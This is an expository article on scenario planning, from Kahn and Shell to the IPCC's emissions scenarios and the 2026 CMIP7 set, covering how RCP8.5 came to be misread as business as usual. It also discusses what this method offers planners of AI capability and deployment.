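# Scenario planning for AI capability and deployment in governments and AI laboratories

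## What a scenario is and why planners use one

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast with much confidence. Planners write a few contrasting accounts of how events could unfold, then check their plans against each one. American defence analysts developed the method during the Cold War, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought it into business around 1970, and climate scientists have used their own version for decades. Governments and research groups now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), because they must make decisions today about systems whose abilities in 2030 nobody knows.

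The UK's Government Office for Science published *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios. Think tanks also write scenarios, including *Advanced AI Possible Futures* by the Centre for Future Generations in Europe and *AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project in the United States. Staff of the Centre for Future Generations consulted the *AI 2027* team and met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise one another's drafts, so similarities between two sets of scenarios are weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had worked independently. The laboratories that build the most advanced AI systems mostly plan through published safety frameworks instead, which list dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company intends to take as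 its models approach them.

### Forecast, projection, target and scenario

People use these four words loosely, but one example can show how they differ. The example uses the measure of AI ability that scenario writers cite most readily, the time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a system with a 12-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the system itself takes. The Government Office for Science gives about 4 minutes for the best systems of March 2024 and 12 hours for those of February 2026. It adds that the measure covers software tasks, that a 50% success rate is only partial reliability, and that the figure does not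 imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work.

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with a probability or a range. For example, someone might put a 60% chance on the time horizon passing one working month before the end of 2030, a forecast that can be checked against what happens. Climate science uses the word in the same sense, for an attempt to estimate the actual evolution of the climate, usually in probabilities. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) reprints this definition in its *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms*.

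A projection describes what would follow if an assumption held. For climate scientists it is the simulated response of the climate to a given scenario of emissions; for AI it is often a line extended on a chart. The Centre for Future Generations reported that the time horizon had doubled every seven months for six years, and worked out what would follow if that continued. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to roughly 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work, by February 2030. But the two figures that the British office gives imply a doubling about every three months, which would bring the 2030 time horizon to close to four centuries of one person's labour. Both calculations are correct, but neither commits anyone to a view about 2030, because each result depends on the assumption that its doubling rate continues.

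A target is a state of affairs that somebody wants and commits to bringing about. For example, a minister might set a target that AI agents will do half of her department's month-long software jobs by 2030, under human review. Planners then reason backwards from the target. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes this goal-oriented approach as choosing a future to reach or avoid, then asking which sequence of events might lead there.

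A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold, offered without the claim that it will. In one scenario, chip supply tightens in 2027 and the time horizon of AI agents levels off at about a working week. Agents are cheap by then, so firms still give them routine programming, and by 2030 few junior programmers can find a first job. In another, the time horizon reaches several months, but insurers refuse to cover unsupervised agents after two expensive failures, and most firms supervise them closely. Used together, the two form a small scenario set. Events cannot refute either scenario as they can refute a forecast. A critic would have to challenge the causal story, for example by questioning whether cheap agents would spread that fast, or show that the pair does not help anyone plan.

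The example also separates capability from deployment, which people often merge when they talk about "AI progress". Capability means what the most advanced AI systems can do when somebody tests or uses them well. Deployment, which some reports call adoption, means how widely people use AI systems and how much autonomy they give them. The first scenario has modest capability and heavy deployment, while the second has high capability and light deployment. Junior programmers lose more jobs in the first. METR's time horizon measures a narrow part of capability and does not measure deployment.

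*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) defines a scenario as a possible, plausible and internally consistent narrative about the future and forces outside the planner's control, belonging to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Scholars of scenario planning have long complained that nobody agrees on a definition. Spaniol and Rowland searched the literature back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", and found 77 definitions among the 405 results. They built their composite definition by counting the words in these. "Future" was the most common, with 85 uses, followed by "description", "possible", "plausible" and "story".

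The definitions do agree, but the method somewhat overstates how much. The count included paraphrases and quotations of earlier definitions, so popular wordings were counted more than once, and most of the texts came from the tradition that grew out of Shell. The two authors also excluded every statement of what scenarios are not, which removed the contrast with forecasting that many definitions state prominently. For example, the definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes a scenario as based on a coherent set of assumptions about driving forces, then states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts" (quoted in McGuinness Institute, 2022).

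### Kahn at RAND, Wack at Shell

Scenario planning goes back to Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at RAND, the research organisation that served the US Air Force. He wrote about nuclear war in a level of detail that appalled many readers. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes the hypothetical wars in his best-known book, which included casualty estimates and accounts of how the survivors would live and rebuild. The word "scenario" came from film. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland relay, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it to Kahn because the newer term "screenplay" lacked dignity, and Kahn liked that the word emphasised making up a story over forecasting.

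Kahn left to co-found the Hudson Institute in 1961. In 1967, he and Anthony Wiener explained what scenarios were for in a text now available as Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. Scenarios widen the range of possibilities that an analyst considers. They make the analyst work through details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and they show political, economic and psychological factors acting on each other at once. They also serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce, as in planning for nuclear war or advanced AI.

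Kahn and Wiener also addressed the objection that a scenario may be so far from reality that it misleads. They answered that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device", and that critics can hardly be sure a scenario departs from a reality nobody yet knows. This answer is only partly satisfying, because if nobody can tell whether a scenario has lost touch with reality, nobody can tell whether it teaches anything either. Kahn and Wiener did concede that particular scenarios deserve criticism even if the method does not. They called plausibility a great virtue in a scenario, but warned planners not to limit themselves to the most plausible or probable events, since history keeps producing sequences of events that observers would have dismissed. Planners still face this tension when they decide how extreme a set of scenarios should be.

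Shell learned the technique directly from Kahn. In 1967, its planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland took part in an exercise he led at the Hudson Institute, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history written from the company's scenario archives. At the time, Shell planned from computerised forecasts that covered the next six years and assumed steady growth.

*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes Wack's first attempt at scenario planning, for Shell's French company. He crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, to get four scenarios. They were tidy but useless, because managers could see that things might go four ways but had no idea what to do about it. Wack concluded that planners must first separate what is uncertain from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived.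 His example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which planners can predict that the flood will reach the towns downstream some days later.

The causes of an oil shortage were already in place. Wack's team sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and their ability to spend oil income at home, and found that no country had plenty of both. The countries with the most oil therefore had little reason to keep raising production for money they could not use. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers one family of scenarios in which supply ran short around 1975 and another in which it was sufficient. They named one scenario in the second family "three miracles" because it required huge discoveries in several regions at once, producers willing to drain their fields for the benefit of consumers, and years without a war or a serious accident. Shell's exploration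 staff gave each region about a 30% chance of the necessary finds. If those chances were independent, the chance of success in three regions would be less than 3%. The scenario was meant to show managers how much luck business as usual required.

The crisis arrived in the autumn of 1973, about two years ahead of the date in the scenarios. Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". But Wack wrote that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios, and the shock of finding this out made him redesign them. *Ghost in a Shell* treats the success story as partly a myth that Wack's disciples and historians paid by Shell helped to build. It argues that the company also used scenarios to persuade, showing governments and the public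 a future in which big oil companies still had a place. The most famous case in the field is therefore one company's experience, told largely by insiders, with nothing to compare it against. It does show that scenarios can describe a coming disruption well without changing how most of an organisation acts.

### Deep uncertainty and the four kinds of futures

Wack argued that better forecasting was not enough, because forecasts work only as long as tomorrow resembles today and so "will fail when they are needed most". He cited a study of leading American economic forecasters, who did well for more than half of the period after 1970 but missed badly at the turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts had the US economy growing by 2.1% in 1982; it shrank by 1.8%. The misses are real, but an advocate of scenarios picked them, and they establish only that forecasts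 fail at turning points, not whether managers with scenarios do better at them.

The British office bases its case on deep uncertainty, in which planners know neither the outcome nor the range of possible outcomes. It contrasts this with risk, where data and calculation help. Wack illustrated the difference with an example from the oil industry. A manager deciding whether to drill does not know what lies under the rock, but he can use geological theory, compare similar formations and spread his bets over many wells. Planners had no such help in judging how oil exporters would behave once they held the upper hand. Planners for AI are nearer to the second position, because there is no earlier case of machines taking over month-long intellectual work. Still, the office overstates its point when it writes that more data cannot resolve uncertainty. Some of what looks uncertain is the result of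 events that have already happened, as Wack learned from data on reserves and import needs.

Government foresight distinguishes possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. In the time horizon example, four centuries of work by 2030 is possible because no known law forbids it. It becomes plausible only when somebody can explain where the chips, the money and the training methods would come from, in a causal story that an informed reader can accept. Probable futures are those that the evidence favours, and forecasters try to identify them. Preferred futures are the ones somebody wants. Spaniol and Rowland note that schools of scenario work divide along the same lines. The Shell tradition looks for plausible futures, a French school called *la prospective* looks for preferred ones, and a third school, which adjusts trends by probabilities, looks for probable ones.

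A plausible scenario can still be improbable. Each event added to a story can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true, yet the added detail often makes it easier to believe. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* draws plausible futures as a cone that widens from the present, with the continuation of current trends as its centre line, but the diagram gives no rule for deciding where the cone's edge lies.

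Planners have three ways of choosing the most extreme scenario in a set. Some follow the plausible-pathway convention, in which they publish several pathways (courses of development over time), argue that each has a non-negligible chance of happening, and set the extremes at the edge of what is plausible. Others include a worst-case scenario, the one with the greatest harm. Still others include a highest-case scenario, the one in which AI capability rises fastest or furthest, regardless of harm.

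## How climate assessment builds its scenario sets

Climate researchers have followed something like the plausible-pathway convention for a quarter of a century and have rebuilt their method twice. In 2000 they wrote stories about society and calculated emissions from them. Around 2010 they separated the climate side of a scenario from the social side. In 2026 they published the design of a new set of seven scenarios, with an explicit definition of what counts as plausible.

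### Four storylines and forty scenarios

Warming by 2100 depends on greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on population, economic growth and technology. Nobody can forecast these that far ahead, so the IPCC published a *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000, replacing scenario sets from 1990 and 1992. The report started from four storylines, which are short narratives about how the world develops. The IPCC's data centre describes them as combinations of two tendencies, one towards either economic or environmental values and the other towards either a more global or a more regional world. Wack's first scenarios for Shell's French company had the same two-by-two layout.

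The IPCC's *Box SPM-1* summarises the four worlds. A1 has very rapid economic growth, a population that peaks in mid-century and a narrowing gap between rich and poor regions. In A2, regions rely on themselves, population keeps growing, and technology advances more slowly and unevenly. B1 has the same population as A1, but its economy moves towards services and clean technology. B2 has moderate growth and relies on local solutions.

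Six modelling teams turned the narrative storylines into emissions figures using integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link population, the economy, energy and land use to emissions. The teams produced 40 scenarios, grouped into families by storyline. For 26 of them, the teams used common assumptions about population and economic output, which made it easier to see how much the choice of model affected the results. For the other 14, the teams interpreted the storylines in their own ways.

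Scenarios within the A1 family differ in energy technology but share the other driving forces. One group depends heavily on fossil fuels (A1FI), another mostly avoids them (A1T), and a third uses a balance of sources (A1B). Fast growth leads firms to replace their equipment quickly, so small early differences between these groups can become large by 2100.

Climate modellers needed a few scenarios while the report was still in draft, so the writers chose one marker scenario for each family. They based each choice on which early version best reflected the storyline and on the features of specific models. The markers received the closest scrutiny, but the report described them as no more or less likely than the other scenarios.

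The IPCC attached no probabilities to any of its 40 scenarios and called all the scenario groups equally sound. It also used an even number of scenario families, which *Working Group III* explained in 2001 helps to avoid the impression that one case is central or most likely. *Emissions Scenarios* advised users to include more than one family in most analyses.

This neutrality had limits. The writers left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios that they regarded as outliers in the literature, which is hard to do without some opinion about likelihood. Their terms of reference also excluded new climate initiatives, so no scenario explicitly included the emissions targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The scenarios therefore did not show what such a treaty might achieve.

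### Separating the climate from the society

In its 2000 report, the IPCC sorted its scenarios by cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Some scenarios with different driving forces fell into the same category, while some with similar driving forces fell into different ones. This cast doubt on the report's own layout, because neither a scenario's storyline nor its emissions total could be reliably inferred from the other. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a US government review of scenario practice, pointed out that this matters for policy because two societies with similar emissions can face quite different problems in cutting them.

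The process was also slow because climate modellers had to wait for emissions scenarios, and impact researchers had to wait for climate results. For the 2000 set, this sequence took about ten years.

*The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) described a way around both problems. A climate model needs data on gases, particles and land use, but not on people's wealth or how they vote. Researchers could therefore start in the middle of the chain, with radiative forcing, which is the change in the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation caused by changes in the atmosphere, such as added carbon dioxide. Scientists measure it in watts per square metre, here relative to pre-industrial conditions. A forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre is roughly the power of one household LED bulb for every square metre of the Earth's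 surface.

The researchers picked four pathways from published studies and called them representative concentration pathways (RCPs). The number in each name gives an approximate level of forcing. In RCP8.5, forcing passes 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 and is still rising. In RCP6.0 and RCP4.5 it levels off near those values after 2100, and in RCP2.6 it peaks at about 3 before 2100 and then declines. Each RCP is called "representative" because it is only one of many scenarios that would lead to the same forcing, and a "pathway" because the route over time matters as well as the end point.

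The selection began with 324 published scenarios, of which 32 met the criteria and could supply the necessary data. The criteria again required an even number, to stop readers from treating the middle case as the best estimate. The pathways also had to be far enough apart to produce distinguishable results in climate models. RCP8.5's carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry were at the 90th percentile of published reference scenarios. That percentile describes what modellers had published, which may differ from what is likely to happen. Moss and colleagues stated that the RCPs were neither forecasts nor policy recommendations, but many readers later treated RCP8.5 as a forecast.

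Other researchers separately wrote the social half of the scenarios, the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). These are five accounts of how population, the economy and technology could develop. In SSP3, nationalism revives, regions compete and countries put up barriers to trade. SSP5 has high economic growth and rapid technological development, and SSP2 takes a middle course. *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research* (van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues, 2014) sets out a matrix with levels of forcing along one axis and the SSPs along the other. Researchers add climate policy separately, through a common set of assumptions.

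*Climate and socio-economic scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (van Vuuren and Carter, 2014) matches two cells of the matrix to older scenarios: RCP8.5 with SSP3 corresponds to A2, and RCP8.5 with SSP5 to the fossil-heavy A1FI. Climate modellers can simulate RCP8.5 once and use the results for both. If the simulations show the sea rising by 70 centimetres at a particular port, that rise applies under both SSPs. Under SSP5, the city is rich and has the engineers to build sea walls, but under SSP3 it is poorer, trade barriers make imported equipment expensive, and its neighbours offer little help, so far more people are likely to lose their homes. An official can then ask how much of the damage comes from the climate and how much from the society's weakness, which is hard to answer when each storyline has its own climate.

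The separation works because carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so the climate responds to total emissions, regardless of who produced them. The separation is less well justified for land use and for short-lived pollutants such as soot, which have local effects. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, acknowledge that only limited research supports treating scenarios with similar global forcing as interchangeable. Some combinations of society and forcing may also be impossible. Moss and colleagues left open how wide a range of societies could fit a given pathway.

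### The seven scenarios of 2026

The 2026 paper sets out the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh phase, modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so they can compare results. ScenarioMIP is the part of CMIP that decides which futures they simulate. These simulations take a lot of computing time, so the list of scenarios had to be short.

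| Scenario | What happens | Model that supplied the marker |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions are as high as plausible | GCAM |
| High-to-Low | Emissions stay high until the second half of the century, then fall to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | WITCH |
| Medium | Climate policies stay as they were in 2025 | IMAGE |
| Medium-to-Low | Emissions follow Medium until 2040, then decline gradually to net zero carbon dioxide in 2100 | COFFEE |
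| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2 °C but does not return to 1.5 °C this century | MESSAGE-GLOBIOM-GAINS |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5 °C by as little as plausible and returns to it by 2100 | REMIND-MAgPIE |
| Low-to-Negative | Cuts start later and warming passes 1.5 °C by more, then large-scale carbon removal brings it back by 2100 | AIM |

The scenarios are named for their emissions because climate models calculate the temperatures afterwards. Preliminary estimates put warming in 2100 between about 1.5 °C and almost 3.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average. IAMC, the modellers' consortium, explains in *Scenarios for CMIP7* that even with a lower top scenario, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

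Van Vuuren and colleagues state that the High scenario is not "business as usual" and that readers should not treat Medium as the most likely course. But earlier designs used an even number of scenarios to discourage readers from treating a middle one as the most likely, and the new design has seven, including one called Medium.

Seven modelling teams took part. According to *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026), the data release for the new set, several models produced a version of each scenario, and the organisers selected one as the marker, the version that climate modellers run. The marker had to represent the scenario's written description accurately, and the organisers discussed their choices with CMIP representatives and potential users.

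The other versions let researchers see how far a result depends on the model. Anyone who uses only the markers loses this check, because each of the seven came from a different team. Part of the gap between High and Medium may therefore reflect differences between the GCAM and IMAGE models. Moss and colleagues similarly warned that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other RCPs, because its assumptions differed from theirs.

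Outside users had several chances to object before the climate simulations began. The design work started with a workshop in Reading, England, in June 2023, which had 78 participants and separate discussions on policy and on climate services (ScenarioMIP, 2023). Two webinars followed in September. The organisers sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people late that year and invited scientists and other users to an open review in May 2024. The draft then went through public review at the journal. Most workshop participants were researchers who build or run the models, so the later rounds mattered more for hearing from people who plan flood defences or assess financial risk.

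### What counts as plausible

Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one whose outcomes have a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They distinguish this from a likely scenario, which has a relatively high probability given current trends and common expectations. They call a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to be relevant to the purposes of the exercise, but they set no numerical threshold. One test they suggest is whether a causal pathway leads to the outcome and fits what scientists know about natural and social processes. For scenarios with strong climate policy, they also consider feasibility, including technological, economic and institutional limits.

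The definition depends on purpose, so the same scenario can be plausible for one user and implausible for another. A team choosing a few futures for expensive simulations might ignore a one-in-a-thousand event, but an engineer designing a dam might have to plan for it.

Emissions in the High scenario are meant to be "as high as plausible", so at least one cause of emissions has to be pushed to the limit of plausibility. In this scenario, governments abandon climate policy, perhaps because voters oppose wind farms or worry about jobs in the fossil fuel industry. Renewable energy might stop getting cheaper because the materials for batteries and solar panels are scarce or hard to trade. The modelling teams tested High with both SSP3 and SSP5 and got fairly similar emissions. They preferred SSP3 for High because a society that struggles to adapt is more informative for research on impacts. They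 used SSP5 for High-to-Low because its strong institutions and advanced technology make a late fall in emissions more plausible.

The authors also checked whether there would be enough fuel for High, which uses considerably more than the known reserves that companies can extract at current prices, but less than estimates of total resources, which include undiscovered and currently uneconomic deposits. In 2100, emissions across the set are at most about a third above today's level. The top scenario of the previous set went higher, and they now call its emissions implausible because of cheaper renewables, new climate policy and recent emission trends.

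At the other end, the Very Low scenario has to be "as low as plausible", particularly in how far warming exceeds 1.5 °C. Until 2030, the teams could assume only ambitious but realistic changes, given current technology, policy and official pledges. After that, they could assume faster climate policy, within limits on how fast industry can deploy low-carbon technology and how much carbon dioxide people can remove and store. Even so, in the preliminary estimate, warming in the lowest scenario no longer stays below 1.5 °C throughout the century, so the range has narrowed at both ends.

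The paper calls plausibility "a subjective judgment" and acknowledges that the future may fall outside its range. The judgment is also conditional, because the scenarios leave out the damage climate change would do, such as ruined harvests and slower economic growth. The paper gives two reasons for this. Other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate damage, and they would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Integrated assessment models also cover only part of the possible damage, so including it would give an incomplete and somewhat arbitrary result.

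The omission matters most for High, where the damage would be greatest. A world that suffered badly from warming might grow more slowly and emit less, or its voters might demand climate policy again. High is plausible only if one ignores these reactions. In the stories behind High-to-Low and Medium-to-Low, the impacts people observe do help bring about stricter policy, but the damage still has no effect on the economy.

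Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios. They note that some researchers have produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but say that these require methodological choices and subjective judgments that are not widely shared. The lack of agreement is a better reason than the subjectivity, since they admit that plausibility is subjective too. People can agree that a scenario meets a low standard of plausibility without agreeing on how likely it is. Van Vuuren and colleagues do expect readers to consider High and Very Low less likely than the scenarios between them, but they leave further judgments to later research.

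They are less strict about the period after 2100. They extend every scenario to 2500 and check the extensions only against physical limits, such as the supply of fossil fuels and the space for storing captured carbon. The extended High scenario eventually leads to about 6 °C of warming and may use more fossil fuel than proven and probable reserves contain. They include it partly to learn how the Earth responds under extreme conditions. The main set stays within the plausible range for this century, but they encourage other researchers to write scenarios above and below it.

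### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure would work for AI. Planners can write the storylines before they attach numbers, ask several teams to quantify the same storyline, and publish all the versions alongside the one they recommend. They can also state what they assumed when they judged a scenario plausible. For example, a scenario of very fast AI progress might assume that no serious accident leads governments to restrict the technology before 2030. Readers need to know about that assumption because faster progress could make such an accident more likely.

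AI planners could also build a matrix, with levels of capability along one axis and societies along the other. A time horizon of one working month would then be paired both with a country that retrains its programmers and with one that does not. The two axes would be less independent than in climate research, because AI companies pay for chips and training partly with money from customers, so how widely people use AI affects how capable it becomes. Some combinations of high capability and low deployment may therefore be hard to sustain.

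The bigger difference is that climate research has a physical model linking emissions to warming. Given a path of emissions, climate models can calculate gas concentrations, forcing and temperature rise, using physics that scientists can test against past measurements. The results still span a fairly wide range. No established theory lets AI planners calculate from a path of chip spending which tasks AI systems will complete in 2030. They have only trend lines, and the results depend heavily on the doubling rate they assume. They also lack a common unit like the watt per square metre, which lets climate scientists add up the effects of different gases. The time horizon can't serve as one because it covers mainly software tasks.

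Climate researchers only have to judge which emissions are plausible, because they use models to calculate the resulting warming. AI planners have to judge both how much companies might spend and what abilities the money would buy. They have no model connecting spending to abilities, so a mistake about abilities would enter the scenario uncorrected. They therefore have less reason to be confident about either end of the plausible range.

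## How RCP8.5 came to be read as a forecast, and why it was dropped

RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways that climate researchers chose around 2010, and its developers offered it as a high case. Over the next decade, many scientists, officials and journalists came to treat it as what would happen if governments did nothing new about climate change. In April 2026, the researchers who design the common scenarios called emissions at that level implausible and left them out of the new set.

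### A very high baseline

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a scenario based on a revised version of A2, the older storyline of self-reliant regions. In this scenario, population grows quickly, incomes rise slowly and technology improves only modestly, so people use a great deal of energy and burn a lot of coal. Governments adopt no climate policy. Emissions are therefore high, and the paper is subtitled "A scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions".

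Researchers can use a scenario without climate policy as a baseline for comparing policies. RCP8.5 was higher than roughly nine in ten of the published no-policy baselines, though about 40 published scenarios reached a similar level of forcing. According to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2019) in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, RCP8.5's developers wrote that "no likelihood or preference" attached to any of the four pathways.

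Detlef van Vuuren, lead author of the overview paper on the four pathways, told Hausfather that a lower baseline was more likely. Emissions get as high as in RCP8.5 only if several things happen together, such as rapid population growth and heavy use of coal. Many more combinations lead to a forcing of 6 or 7 watts per square metre, because a high value for one factor can offset a low value for another.

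### How "business as usual" stuck

Keywan Riahi and the other modellers who developed RCP8.5 first called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning it was at the upper end of the many possible futures without climate policy. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. Other researchers kept "business as usual" but dropped "high-emission", and came to treat RCP8.5 as the single baseline instead of one high baseline among many.

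The make-up of the set encouraged this, because the other three pathways all came from model runs with climate policy. Anyone who wanted climate simulations of a world without such policy had only RCP8.5. The designers had warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three, but had no alternative to offer. The SSPs, which came with a range of baselines, appeared in 2017, about five years late. By 2019, Glen Peters of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO thought that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers understood why the RCPs and SSPs existed.

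Nobody seems to know how many papers wrongly called RCP8.5 business as usual. Hausfather wrote of "hundreds" but didn't describe a systematic count.

The label also reached people who plan for floods and droughts. CIRC's *Human Choice, Warming, & Emissions*, a guide from a climate service for the US Pacific Northwest, tends to use just two of the pathways and describes the high one as keeping things business as usual. A local official who sees only those two will naturally assume the high one is what happens without action.

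Government scientists went further in the US Fourth National Climate Assessment, claiming that emissions were tracking RCP8.5. In reply to such claims, Peters argued that every scenario looks on track in its early years because modellers start them all from the same point. A match over the first decade is therefore almost no evidence of which scenario will fit in 2080.

Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "business as usual". *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), from the Canadian climate service PCIC, takes it to mean current policies without significant further emissions cuts. Others took it to mean no climate policy at all. Chris Field, a former co-chair of the IPCC's working group on impacts, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, used this second meaning in 2021 when they wrote that it was still "100% accurate"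 to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway without climate policy. Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of the scenario, quotes that passage to criticize them in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026).

They had a case by their own definition, since RCP8.5 was one no-policy pathway. But by 2021 many countries had climate policies, so "business as usual" was a much less accurate label for a no-policy scenario than it had been in 2011.

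### Coal, and the match with past emissions

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi made the most specific criticism in 2017. They pointed out that RCP8.5 needs a five-fold increase in global coal use by the end of the century, which they called "exceptionally unlikely" (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). In the scenario, people turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for that.

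Their argument about demand is stronger than their argument about reserves, because reserves can grow if prices rise or mining improves. It is much harder to explain why anyone would pay to mine five times as much coal, and turn some of it into petrol, when solar panels, wind turbines and batteries keep getting cheaper.

In 2019, Ritchie and Hausfather argued that business as usual now meant about 3 °C of warming, not 4 °C or 5 °C. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case "as the most likely outcome". They repeated the request with Piers Forster in the 2026 essay *On the death of RCP8.5*.

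Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later in 2020. They found that the scenario's total carbon dioxide emissions over the previous 15 years were within 1% of the actual total. They also argued that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and that its emissions in 2100 were still highly plausible.

The first finding is true but weak, because a running total is slow to show a change in annual emissions. Suppose a scenario has emissions growing by 2% a year for 15 years, but actual emissions match it for only ten years and then stay flat. In year 15, actual annual emissions are about 9% below the scenario, but the 15-year totals differ by only about 2%. According to McSweeney and colleagues, real-world emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then their growth flattened, and over the past decade they have been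 closer to RCP4.5.

The claim about mid-century is harder to dismiss for someone planning only to 2050, because warming differs less between scenarios by then than by 2100. Hausfather and Peters still disputed it in a 2020 letter, *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions*. The claim about 2100 has held up worst. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) estimates that carbon dioxide emissions between 2024 and 2100 will total about 2,800 billion tonnes if governments keep their 2025 policies, compared with roughly 7,600 billion in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

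A better defence of RCP8.5 is that it is useful for research, whatever its likelihood. Strong warming stands out more clearly from natural variation in the weather, so researchers can detect its effects with fewer simulations. Some risks appear only at high temperatures. Using RCP8.5 also lets modellers compare new results with those from older high scenarios. Finally, the climate may amplify the effect of emissions. When researchers fed the emissions behind RCP8.5 into models that calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, the resulting concentrations averaged 44 parts per million more than the pathway specified.

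These are good reasons to simulate RCP8.5, but they don't justify telling a city that the results show its expected future. The IPCC took the same view in its 2022 report on mitigation, in a passage reprinted in the University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5*. It called high-end scenarios "very useful to explore high-end risks", but said they are not typical business-as-usual projections and researchers should not present them that way. Keywan Riahi, whose phrase had helped to start the confusion, was the chapter's first-named author.

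Some climate scientists thought the dispute was mostly about words. In *BAU wow wow*, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not think the change was very substantive. He is right as far as climate modelling goes, since a scenario's name does not affect the simulation. But it matters a great deal to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall whether 4 °C of warming is what she should expect or a severe case that she should be able to survive.

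### What the scientists decided in 2026

Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of trends in renewable energy costs, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. They cited the 2020 article by Hausfather and Peters in support.

SSP5-8.5 was hard to reach from the start, because only one of the five SSPs could produce such high emissions. In the middle-of-the-road SSP2, a future without climate policy led to a forcing of about 6.5 watts per square metre. SSP5-8.5 has about 20% higher carbon dioxide emissions at the end of the century than RCP8.5, and it assumes a small, very rich population instead of a large, poor one.

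The research teams released the final emissions data for the new scenarios on 1 September 2026. Hausfather ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model, so the differences in warming come from the emissions alone.

| Highest scenario | Year published | Central estimate of warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.1 °C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9 °C | 3.7–6.5 °C |
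| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.2 °C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |

Projected warming in the highest scenario barely changed over three generations of scenarios, then fell by more than a degree. In High, the new highest scenario, the world emits 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5.

The decision may rule out SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario of the previous set, as well as SSP5-8.5. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, writes that the scientists declared both implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues name only SSP5-8.5 in their statement on the high end. But the High scenario is supposed to be as high as plausible, and total emissions in SSP3-7.0 are about a third higher than in High, so Pielke's conclusion seems to follow from the design.

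Very high warming remains possible even if very high emissions are implausible, because the climate may respond more strongly than the central estimate. The range for the High scenario reaches 4.4 °C in 2100, and even in Medium, Hausfather finds about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by then. Warming continues after 2100, and by 2150 the chance of exceeding 4 °C is about 25% in Medium and about 60% in High. The chance of exceeding 5 °C by 2150 in High is roughly 20%. These figures all assume that the world follows the given scenario, so they are not the overall odds of such warming.

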